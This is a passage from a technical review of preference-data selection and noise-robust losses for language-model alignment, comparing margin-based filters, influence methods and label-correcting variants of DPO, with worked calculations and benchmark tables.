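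One experiment suggests that the exact cut-off makes little difference over a wide range. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method that builds pairs from responses by the model and by a stronger teacher. A judge rates the responses, and the method keeps only pairs whose ratings differ by a minimum amount. When this minimum was raised from one point to five, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, with the highest value at three points.

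The method's developers earlier found that filtering by margin worked better than training on all pairs. The newer experiment has no unfiltered run, so it compares only stricter and looser filters. The number of training updates also changed with the amount of data, which makes the effect of the margin hard to isolate. The larger margins came from worse rejected responses. As the required margin rose, the average rating of rejected responses fell from 3.70 to 0.92, while the average for preferred responses stayed at about 5.9.

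## The case for keeping pairs with small or middling margins

When a pair has a large margin, the model already ranks the two responses as the label does. Training on such a pair changes the model little, so a filter that keeps the largest margins may fill the training set with uninformative pairs. Researchers who take this view prefer pairs with small margins, or exclude both the largest and the smallest. Their methods differ in whether "small" means close to zero or far below zero.

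### How much a pair can still teach

The DPO gradient weights each pair by one minus the probability that the model assigns to the pair's label. This weight falls from 0.50 at a scaled margin of 0 to 0.007 at a scaled margin of 5, so a tied pair changes the model about 75 times as much, other things being equal. With β at 0.1, a scaled margin of 5 equals an unscaled margin of 50, so a pair keeps contributing until the model has learned it very thoroughly.

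The weight is also the model's estimate of the chance that the label is wrong, so the pairs with the most influence on training have the most doubtful labels. Suppose the estimate is accurate, and let *p* be the probability that the label is right. Right labels push the model toward the better response and wrong ones push it away, both with weight 1 − *p*, so the expected net push toward the better response is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

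| Scaled margin | Chance label is right | Weight | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.67 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The net push is largest at a margin of about 1.1 and is negative when the margin is negative. If every label were right, the net push would equal the weight, and the pairs with the lowest margins would be the most useful. This is a rough calculation rather than a published result, and a model's probabilities are seldom as accurate as it requires. Still, it suggests the best range of margins depends on how many labels are wrong.

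### Choosing pairs before labelling

Researchers first favoured small margins because annotation is expensive. In active learning, the study of which examples are worth labelling, a common tactic is to pay for labels only where the model is unsure. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) applied this tactic to DPO in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They gave Llama-3-8B some initial preference training, sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and computed the implicit margin for all 28 pairs per prompt. From each prompt they took the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. The reward model PairRM then labelled the selected pairs in place of a human.

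On AlpacaEval 2, pairs with the smallest margins gave better results than random pairs, which gave better results than pairs with the largest margins. The order was the same when the researchers ranked pairs across the whole dataset instead of within each prompt. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins to the other 15,000 made the model clearly worse. Over three rounds with 5,000 labels each, the model improved steadily with the smallest-margin pairs, while random selection ended in a decline.

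These pairs had no labels yet, so their margins had no sign, and a small margin could only mean that the model scored the two responses almost equally. The model's ranking agreed with PairRM on 54% to 55% of the small-margin pairs, barely better than chance, so the labels added new information. It agreed on only 61% to 63% of the large-margin pairs, which means that more than a third of them had large negative margins once PairRM had labelled them. Such pairs receive a high weight in training, so the poor results of large margins in this experiment can't be due only to pairs that the model had already learned.

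PairRM was also one of the two judges of the trained models, alongside GPT-4. It applies the same standard to every pair, whereas human labels on near-ties are closer to random, so the benefit may be smaller with human annotators. The starting model and the number of labels may matter too. Yang and colleagues contrast their finding with an earlier method by Muldrew and colleagues, which favours large margins because it assumes training starts from a base model with very few labels.

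### Keeping the lowest signed margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, select small-margin pairs from data that is already labeled. They compute each pair's implicit margin by comparing an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, already trained with DPO on other data, with its checkpoint from before preference training. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins and use them to train a different model.

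They justify this by describing small-margin pairs as boundary cases, where the model is uncertain and the gradient is large. However, according to a footnote, they rank pairs by the signed margin, not the absolute one, so the bottom of the ranking holds the pairs where the scoring model rates the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. Reward models fail to confirm 20–30% of the labels in popular datasets, so the scoring model probably disagrees with more than a tenth of them. If it does, every selected pair has a negative margin, and the method would keep the pairs that SeRA discards first.

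The theoretical argument doesn't cover pairs with negative margins. It places the maximum gradient weight at a margin of zero, although the weight keeps rising toward 1 as the margin becomes more negative. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this but set negative margins aside as undesirable and assume that well-aligned data has none.

The results are still better than those from random selection. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO. RewardBench is a collection of test pairs in which one response is known to be better. SHP consists of human preferences, and the labels in the other three datasets are largely automatic.

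| Dataset | Reward model: lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO win rate: lowest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The win rate is only about one point higher than with random pairs, but it is higher on all four datasets. Qi and colleagues write in their summary that their reward models beat those trained on all pairs in over 67.5% of cases, but their table, which also splits the scores by category, shows this in only 11 of 20 (55%).

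The comparison included three other selection methods. One favours text that is hard to compress, another favours varied pairs, and the third, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest pairs. Selective DPO scored 1.3 to 3.1 points lower in length-controlled win rate than the lowest-margin pairs, and never higher than random selection. Its reward models were also less accurate than those trained on the lowest-margin pairs, but they beat random selection on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two views, but Selective DPO normally keeps half the data. Here it kept only 10%, which may have been mostly pairs that were too easy for the model to learn much from.

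Two results suggest that some of the lowest-margin pairs do have wrong labels. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on only the 5% of SHP pairs with the lowest margins, its accuracy fell to 62.8%, compared with 70.6% at 10% and a peak of 71.1% at 15%. A shortage of data is an unlikely cause, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and an UltraFeedback subset a third that size gave 73.3%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which mostly have a definite answer, models trained on the selected pairs also scored lower than models trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets, by up to 5.7 points.

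Response length explains at most part of the benefit. Implicit rewards add up over a response's tokens, so long responses can reach more extreme margins. The selected responses were about 7% longer than average. But choosing the longest 10% of the Skywork pairs gave an accuracy of 73.0%, below the 75.9% from selection by margin.

### Alignment potential

An explicit margin can be large while the implicit one is small. Huang and colleagues argue that these are the pairs to keep. In the ideal solution to the RLHF problem, the two margins are equal, because the language model has fully absorbed the reward model's preferences. The distance between them therefore indicates how much a model still has to learn from a pair. They call their measure alignment potential:

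$$M_{AP}=|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)|-|\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)|$$

Here *r* is the explicit reward and *r̂* the implicit one. One of their example prompts contains a passage describing Tabasco as a brand of hot sauce and a question about whether the two are the same, to be answered with 0 for false or 1 for true. The preferred response is 0 with an explanation, and the rejected response is 1 without one. The explicit rewards are 10.3 and 3.4, a margin of 6.9, and the implicit rewards are −1.4 and −7.7, a margin of 6.3. A filter for large explicit margins would keep this pair, while a filter for small implicit margins would drop it. Its alignment potential is 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6, below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so it ranks low. If its implicit margin were 0.5, it would score 6.4 and rank near the top.

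The derivation implies signed margins, but Huang and colleagues use absolute values to guard against errors by the reward model. The mislabelled pair has an explicit margin of +6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5. The signed difference is 11.7, which would make the pair look extremely valuable, whereas the difference between the absolute values is 0.7. GPT-4 rejudged samples from the top tenth under each version and agreed with the labels more often for the absolute one. However, the absolute version also discards pairs in which the reward model is right and the language model is confidently wrong, even though the language model could learn the most from them.

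The paper's theorem applies to an idealised case in which the true rewards are known. It compares training on random pairs with always training on the pair whose implicit margin is furthest from the true one. If a prompt has *n* possible responses, each step on a random pair removes on average 1/*n* of the remaining squared error, and each step on the furthest pair removes at least 2/*n*. Choosing the furthest pair therefore takes less than half as many steps, and in a simulation with ten responses it took about a sixth as many. But the theorem assumes exact preference probabilities instead of single labels that may be wrong. It also keeps the signs of the margins, so it supports the version that the researchers gave up because of noise.

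In practice, the link to the ideal solution is even weaker. DPO margins are zero before training, so Huang and colleagues use SimPO's reward from a model that has not yet trained on the pairs. Their implicit margin therefore reflects only how probable the two texts are under that model. They also divide each margin by its standard deviation and tune the relative weight of the two margins.

The method still worked well in their tests. They kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it on them. Compared with training on random subsets of the same size, this raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for one model and 6.2 for the other. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Alignment potential also gave better results than either margin alone.

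Another experiment shows what the implicit margin adds to the explicit one. The models wrote new prompts and responses, and the researchers selected 10,000 pairs either by alignment potential or by explicit margin. Compared with selecting by explicit margin, selecting by alignment potential raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 to 2.9 points for Llama but only by 0.1 to 0.6 for Gemma.

### Pairs of medium influence

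Zhang and colleagues set out to measure which pairs help instead of deducing it from the loss. The direct way would be to train the model with and without each pair and compare its loss on held-out validation pairs, which would take thousands of training runs. An influence function approximates the result from gradients. In the simplified form used here, the influence of a pair *d* is

$$\text{IF}(d)\approx\nabla L(\theta;D_{\text{val}})^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(\theta;d)$$

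where *L* is the average loss on the validation pairs, ℓ is the loss on *d*, and θ stands for the model's parameters. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the influence is positive, and a training step on *d* should also reduce the validation loss. If it is negative, the step should do harm.

They trained two small models on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, computed every pair's influence after each epoch, and divided the pairs into thirds. They then continued training on each third separately and followed the results on 300 test pairs:

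- **Lowest influence:** the test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero.
- **Medium influence:** the test loss fell steadily and the margin grew.
- **Highest influence:** the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing.

The last result is possible because the average margin and the average loss can rise together, even though a larger margin means a lower loss for any one pair. If two test pairs both have a margin of 1, their average loss is 0.31. If training moves the margins to 6 and −1, the average margin rises to 2.5, but the average loss rises to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which training greatly increases the margins of a few pairs but makes the model worse on many others. They therefore propose a truncated influence function, which keeps only the pairs between a lower and an upper cut-off.

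They attribute the failure of the highest third to noise in the validation labels, and give a derivation in which noise weakens the correlation between measured and true influence. This shows that the top of the ranking is less reliable than it seems, but as long as the correlation is positive, pairs with higher measured influence should still help more on average. The support for choosing the middle therefore comes from the experiments, not the derivation.

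A pair can also have medium influence without having a medium margin. A pair's influence includes the DPO weight, which is close to zero when the model has learned the pair well. Its influence is then close to zero too, which puts it in the middle of a ranking that runs from negative to positive. Zhang and colleagues point this out and count such pairs as high-quality data, which fits poorly with the idea that well-learned pairs are a waste of training.

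Computing influence takes hours even for a small model and a few thousand pairs, so their method, LossDiff-IRM, replaces it with two scores that are faster to compute. LossDiff is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under an auxiliary model trained on the validation pairs. IRM is the signed implicit reward margin. The method trains the model for about one epoch, computes both scores, and keeps only the pairs that fall in the middle range of both. It then trains the model again on the kept pairs.

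For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation between margin and influence reached 0.67 early in training but had dropped to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. One likely reason is that the weights of well-learned pairs shrink toward zero as their margins grow.

The overlap between pairs selected by margin and pairs selected by influence also fell, from about 70% after the first epoch to between 55% and 60% after the fifth. If each method's middle range held 60% of the data, random selection would also give a 60% overlap, so by the fifth epoch margin would match influence no better than chance. Combining margin with LossDiff kept the overlap at 66% or more.

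The main experiments used UltraFeedback and five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. LossDiff-IRM kept 52% to 64% of the training pairs. On AlpacaEval, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against its starting model to 87.1%, compared with 78.4% for all pairs and 75.9% for a random subset of equal size. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.5%, 63.9% and 64.1%. The paper reports an average relative gain of 13.58% over training on all pairs. For Llama with DPO, a relative gain of 11.4% is 8.8 percentage points.

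Selecting by margin alone gave lower win rates than the combined rule, both with DPO and with SLiC, a related method whose loss drops to zero once a pair's margin is large enough. Unlike other filters, LossDiff needs a validation set of about 12,000 labelled pairs. It seems to tolerate errors in those labels, since the selected pairs often gave better results than the full data even after the researchers swapped up to 40% of the validation labels.

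LossDiff-IRM also did better than alignment potential on Llama-3.1-8B, by 3 to 12 points depending on the benchmark. On Qwen3-8B the two were nearly level, with differences between −0.5 and +2.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues claim that a pair's value depends on the model, partly because the selected sets overlapped more between models of the same family than between families. This is indirect evidence, because noisy scores would also make the sets differ. Qi and colleagues tested the claim more directly by training the same Gemma 2 reward model on Skywork pairs selected using three scoring models. Accuracy was 75.9% with Llama 3 as the scoring model, 75.0% with Tulu 3 and 74.9% with Gemma 2, compared with 71.9% for random pairs. The reward model started from the Gemma scoring model, yet the pairs selected using it were no better than the others. Much of a pair's value seems to carry over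 between models, at least for training reward models.

### Well-separated but not extreme pairs

Researchers who build the pairs themselves can set the explicit margin directly. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt they chose seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Pairing these in every possible way gave 21 datasets. They trained four starting models on each dataset with DPO, producing 84 models.

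In most cases, the best choice was a preferred response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below. With these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than when the best response was paired with the worst. Pairs with small explicit margins did much worse. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean instead of two below, the win rate was 34.6%.

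The training losses may explain why both extremes fail. When both responses in a pair were near the top, the loss hardly fell, and the model apparently could not distinguish them. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss of any pairing compared, but not the best model. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Another possibility is that the worst of 200 responses has obvious faults, so a model can learn to avoid it without learning much about quality.

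The exact position of the rejected response may not be critical. For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random responses, which they describe as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. With this rule, sampling more candidates for the preferred response still generally improved the models, whereas choosing both the best and worst responses from ever larger samples did not.

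### What could reconcile the findings

Part of the disagreement arises because "margin" refers to several different quantities. All three pairs below have a clear explicit margin, so they meet the criterion of well-separated responses, but the rules for implicit margins treat them differently.

| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Largest signed margins | Lowest signed margins | Middle range | Alignment potential |
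|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | keep | drop | drop | drop |
| 6 | 0.5 | borderline | drop | keep | keep |
| 6 | −6 | drop | keep | drop | drop |

Selecting for large explicit margins is thus compatible with selecting for small implicit ones, and the pair in the middle row meets both criteria. The methods conflict over the pair in the last row, which only the method of Qi and colleagues would keep.

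Whether a low-margin pair is worth keeping depends on how noisy the labels are. If its label is right, the pair corrects a serious mistake, but if the label is wrong, training on it does the most damage. Selection should therefore favour larger margins for human data with many errors than for data labelled by one consistent reward model. But on Anthropic's human-labelled helpfulness and harmlessness data, training on the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed margins gave a reward-model accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for random pairs. Accuracy should have been far lower if most of those labels had been wrong, so many of the labels that the scoring model contradicted were probably right.

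Model size could also matter, since larger models benefited more from difficult pairs in Selective DPO's experiments. But Qi and colleagues successfully trained a reward model with only 2 billion parameters on the pairs with the lowest margins. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a reward model only has to rank responses, which may require less capacity than learning to write them.

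Finally, what a margin means depends on when in training it is measured. After one epoch, a margin near zero may belong to an ambiguous pair or to one that the model has not learned yet. After several epochs, the model may have memorised wrong labels too, so mislabelled pairs can also have positive margins. Qi and colleagues avoid this by scoring pairs with a model trained on other preference data, but a negative margin may then mean only that the two datasets reflect different preferences.

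## The case for correcting or reweighting pairs instead of deleting them

A filter keeps or drops each pair, even when the margin leaves real doubt about the label. Dropping a mislabelled pair keeps the wrong label out of training, but also discards a prompt and two responses that would make a sound example with the label reversed. If the label was correct, dropping the pair has no benefit. Some researchers therefore keep every pair and change the loss so that a doubtful label has less influence on the model or trains it to prefer the other response.

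Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give figures that show how many correct labels a filter could delete. They randomly swapped up to 30% of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them, and flagged the pairs whose labels the model clearly contradicted. This flagged about 30% of the swapped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. At a swap rate of 20%, that is roughly 1,200 wrong labels and 1,900 right ones. Deleting every flagged pair would therefore remove about three right labels for every two wrong ones, or slightly fewer if some of the unswapped labels were already wrong.

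Some filtering methods include a step to recover part of what they discard. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ROPO, which combines a noise-tolerant loss with filtering, then samples new responses to make up for the information lost with the discarded prompts. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that difficult pairs can destabilise preference training but still carry a useful signal under a different training objective.

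### One correction for every pair

The oldest corrections assume that each label had the same chance ε, the flip rate, of being swapped. Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the DPO loss of a pair with scaled margin m. If the label were reversed, the loss would be ℓ(−m). Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing. It treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε and averages the two losses accordingly:

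$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For a pair with a margin of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, the DPO loss is 0.127, and it would be 2.127 with the label reversed. The cDPO loss is 0.8 × 0.127 + 0.2 × 2.127 = 0.527, and the rDPO loss is (0.8 × 0.127 − 0.2 × 2.127)/0.6 = −0.540. The table also covers a margin of −2, where the model contradicts the label. Its last two rows show the gradient weight, which is how strongly the pair pushes the model toward the labelled response.

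| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at margin 2 | 0.127 | 0.527 | −0.540 |
| Loss at margin −2 | 2.127 | 1.727 | 2.794 |
| Gradient weight at margin 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| Gradient weight at margin −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |

The negative loss in rDPO offsets the larger loss from wrong labels. Suppose the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 2, and 80% of labels are right. The rDPO loss is −0.540 when the label is right and 2.794 when it is wrong. The average is 0.127, exactly the DPO loss with a correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds at every margin, so the rDPO loss is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on clean data.

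Label smoothing, as used in cDPO, biases the learned preference. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A and a fifth of the labels are then swapped, 74% of the labels will favour A. With enough data, DPO would learn a preference of 74%, cDPO would smooth this further to 64%, and rDPO would recover the original 90%. However, cDPO limits how thoroughly a model can memorise a wrong label, because it stops increasing a pair's margin at 1.39, where the model gives the label a probability of 80%, and reduces any margin above that.

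Each loss shifts the DPO weight by the same amount for every pair, whether or not the label looks suspicious. cDPO subtracts ε, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 here. The gap of 0.76 between the contradicted pair and the confirmed one therefore remains. A wrong label pushes the model even harder under rDPO than under DPO, and the method relies on right labels elsewhere to cancel the effect.

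Cancelling the noise this way requires more pairs. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50%, the bound is infinite because the labels contain no information.

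Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses a different weakness. When a pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so a flexible model can push the margin toward infinity whatever the value of β. IPO sets a finite target for the unscaled margin h:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

With τ at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. A pair that has reached 5 no longer affects training, and one at 8 is pulled back toward 5, so a wrong label can do only limited damage in the long run. But the pull grows with distance from the target, which makes IPO react more sharply than DPO to labels that strongly conflict with the model's preferences. The pull is three times as strong on a pair at −10 as on one at 0, whereas in DPO with β at 0.1, the weight would rise only from 0.50 to 0.73.

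### How these losses perform and what replaced them

Chowdhury and colleagues found that rDPO withstood swapped labels better than DPO and cDPO, both in generating film reviews with a given sentiment and on HH-RLHF. Luo and colleagues later also found that rDPO did better than cDPO when they gave both losses the true flip rate. They measured each model's win rate against a model trained by DPO on unswapped labels. Averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the win rate was 45.3% for rDPO, 40.7% for ordinary DPO and 36.8% for cDPO. cDPO's label smoothing did worse than no correction, which is consistent with the double shrinkage from 90% to 64%.

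Both losses now serve mainly as baselines. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), guards against the worst plausible distribution of the data instead of assuming a flip rate, and needs one extra line of code. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) guard only against uncertainty about the preferences themselves, which amounts to penalising overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

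Other successors estimate reliability separately for each label. *RE-PO* alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training with those probabilities as weights. *PORT* (2026) goes further and reweights individual tokens. Most newer methods that treat pairs individually rely on some form of reward margin, as filters do.

### Soft labels and adaptive margins

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. They averaged each pair's explicit margin across the ten models and called the result its preference strength, μ. μ was negative for about 25% of the training pairs in HH-RLHF and about 15% in TL;DR, even though the models had trained on those labels.

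Instead of discarding these pairs, Wang and colleagues convert each strength into a soft label, σ(μ), and train a new reward model to match it. If *d* is the new model's margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-\sigma(\mu)\log\sigma(d)-(1-\sigma(\mu))\log\sigma(-d)$$

Three of their examples show how widely preference strengths and soft labels vary. One annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to detailed advice on studying for a test. That pair has a strength of −5.86 and a soft label of 0.003, so training almost completely reverses the preference. Two similar questions about a running routine have a strength of 0.003 and a soft label of 0.50, so training treats them as equal. A refusal to reveal a singer's home address, paired with a reply that gives one, has a strength of 9.16 and a soft label of 0.9999.

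An adaptive margin instead subtracts the same strength, μ, from *d* in the ordinary loss, so pairs with a clear preference need a larger lead. (The published formula puts μ outside the logistic function, where it would not affect training. This is presumably a misprint.) For the pair about studying, the loss becomes −log σ(*d* + 5.86), which is already close to zero when the model rates the two replies equally. The wrong label therefore loses most of its effect, but the model never learns the reverse preference. Wang and colleagues found that adaptive margins improved accuracy, but accuracy still declined late in training as the model fitted noise.

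They then trained language models with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those from ordinary RLHF. The soft-label model won 69 of 100 comparisons on harmful prompts and lost 7, but on requests for help it won only 24 and lost 16. On TL;DR, it won 64 and lost 28, while the model trained with adaptive margins alone won 65 and lost 25. Soft labels helped most with harmful prompts, where Wang and colleagues suspect label errors are concentrated.

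Since the soft label is the ensemble's average prediction, the new model largely learns to imitate the ten earlier ones. Averaging removes errors specific to single training runs, but not errors that all ten models learned from the same labels.

### When reversing a label beats deleting the pair

Wang and colleagues also tested label flipping, which simply swaps the responses in the pairs with the lowest strength. Whether this is better than deletion depends on whether more than half of the affected labels are wrong. They sorted the HH-RLHF validation pairs by strength, divided them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them again. It confirmed 16.4% of the original labels in the lowest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the highest. Taking GPT-4's verdicts as correct gives these counts:

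| Group of 500 pairs | Right labels if kept | Right labels if reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest strength | 82 | 418 |
| Strength near zero | 272 | 228 |
| Highest strength | 478 | 22 |

Deleting the lowest group would remove 418 errors. Reversing its labels would also turn those 418 pairs into correct examples, but it would introduce 82 new errors. For pairs with a strength near zero, reversal makes the data slightly worse. Each group holds only about 3% of the validation pairs, so the 16.4% figure applies to the most extreme cases, not to every pair with a negative strength.

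Training results support reversing the labels on a larger share of the data. A reward model trained only on the 20% of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest preference strength scored below chance on the validation set, so it had learned preferences opposite to the usual ones. After Wang and colleagues reversed the labels, these pairs, which a filter would have discarded, were about as useful as ordinary data.

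However, the tenth of Anthropic's data that Qi and colleagues ranked lowest was more useful with its original labels than random pairs were, so reversing those labels would have done serious damage. Qi and colleagues scored pairs with one language model trained on other preference data, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged ten reward models trained on the pairs themselves. The two teams also used different tests. A cut-off for reversing labels therefore can't be carried over from one scoring model to another. It would be safer to train a small reward model on the suspected pairs alone and reverse their labels only if its accuracy falls below 50%.

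Reversing flagged pairs can introduce more errors than it fixes. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, reversing every flagged pair at a 20% flip rate would correct about 1,200 labels but make about 1,900 correct labels wrong. At most half of the flags were right at any flip rate they tested, so they reduced the weight of suspicious pairs instead of reversing them.

Even a perfect scoring model cannot reliably tell from one label whether a close pair was swapped. Luo and colleagues consider an ideal detector that knows the true margin *d* and must decide from a single label whether an annotator's choice was swapped. If swapped and unswapped labels are equally common, its lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a true margin of 1, 5% at 3 and 0.7% at 5. Honest annotators often disagree about close pairs, so one surprising label is weak evidence of a swap. Methods that reverse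 labels can therefore be dependable only where the two responses clearly differ.

### Partial reversal during training

Two methods from 2026 decide how to treat each pair while the model trains, and neither needs a flip rate. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) argue that filtering wastes pairs whose reversed label would be informative. Their method subtracts a running average from each pair's implicit margin and divides the result by a running standard deviation. It converts this standardised margin into three weights that sum to one, for a clean label, a flipped label and a tie. The loss uses these weights to combine ℓ(m), ℓ(−m) and a term that discourages a large margin in either direction. Training begins with ordinary DPO because early margins are unreliable. The correction is stronger when one of the three weights dominates.

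Cho and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The average win rate against DPO on four test sets was 59.0% for the complete method, 51.6% without the flipped state, and 53.4% when the method only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs. It fell to 48.9% without both the cautious start and the confidence rule. These results support reversing pairs over only down-weighting them, but Cho and colleagues chose the four test sets because they showed the clearest trend. On two others, MT-Bench and HH-RLHF, the complete method lost to DPO, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%.

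Subtracting the average margin can also make the method treat a pair as evidence of a flip even though the model agrees with its label. This happens once most margins are positive, because a pair with a small positive margin is then below average. In a test on a larger model with only 5% of labels deliberately swapped, the method gave the flipped state 26.5% of the total weight.

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, corrects only pairs that the model contradicts. It gives each pair a reliability *w* between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the observed label as

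$$P(\text{label})=w\,\sigma(m)+(1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

Setting *w* to 1 gives DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty on low reliability keeps *w* at exactly 1 for every pair with a positive or mildly negative margin. Even a moderate reduction in *w* has a large effect. At a margin of −2, lowering *w* from 1 to 0.75 reduces the gradient weight from 0.88 to 0.17.

As the share of swapped UltraFeedback labels increased from 10% to 30%, DPO's win rate against a model trained by DPO on the unswapped labels fell from 45.9% to 34.5%. RW-DPO's win rate rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, and PLC-DPO's stayed close to 54%. Both methods slightly outperformed DPO even when no labels had been swapped.

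The two methods differed greatly in how accurately they located errors. Between 26% and 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on swapped pairs, around twice what chance would give. PLC-DPO applied almost three times as much correction, but no more of it fell on swapped pairs than chance would give. Since their win rates were equal, the improvement can't come mainly from identifying wrong labels. Perhaps both methods help by weakening the large updates that DPO makes on low-margin pairs, whether or not the labels are right. Accuracy on held-out clean pairs fell slightly with both methods, which also suggests that a higher win rate doesn't prove a method has repaired the labels.

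### Learned weights and capped losses

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, let a small neural network choose the weights. Its inputs are the difference between the two implicit rewards and their sum, and its output is a weight between 0 and 1 that multiplies the pair's DPO loss. Earlier methods of this kind usually trained the weighting network on a set of pairs with reliable labels. Qu and colleagues replace those labels with a consistency test:

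1. Make a trial update of the language model with the current weights.
2. Translate some of the prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged.
3. Where the updated model has a sufficiently confident preference on the original prompt, measure how well it keeps that preference on the reworded one.
4. Adjust the weighting network to improve this consistency, then update the language model with the new weights.

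PACMR-DPO was tested on Llama-2-7B with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels swapped at random. GPT-5.1 compared the resulting model's answers to 800 prompts with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. In the table, a score of 1 means wins and losses were equal, and each 0.1 above 1 means wins exceeded losses by another 10% of all comparisons. The fixed weight is a simpler alternative that multiplies each loss by σ(m), the model's probability that the label is right.

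| Method | TL;DR 20% | TL;DR 30% | TL;DR 40% | HH-RLHF 20% | HH-RLHF 30% | HH-RLHF 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| IPO | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| rDPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Fixed weight | 1.44 | 1.53 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| PACMR-DPO | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

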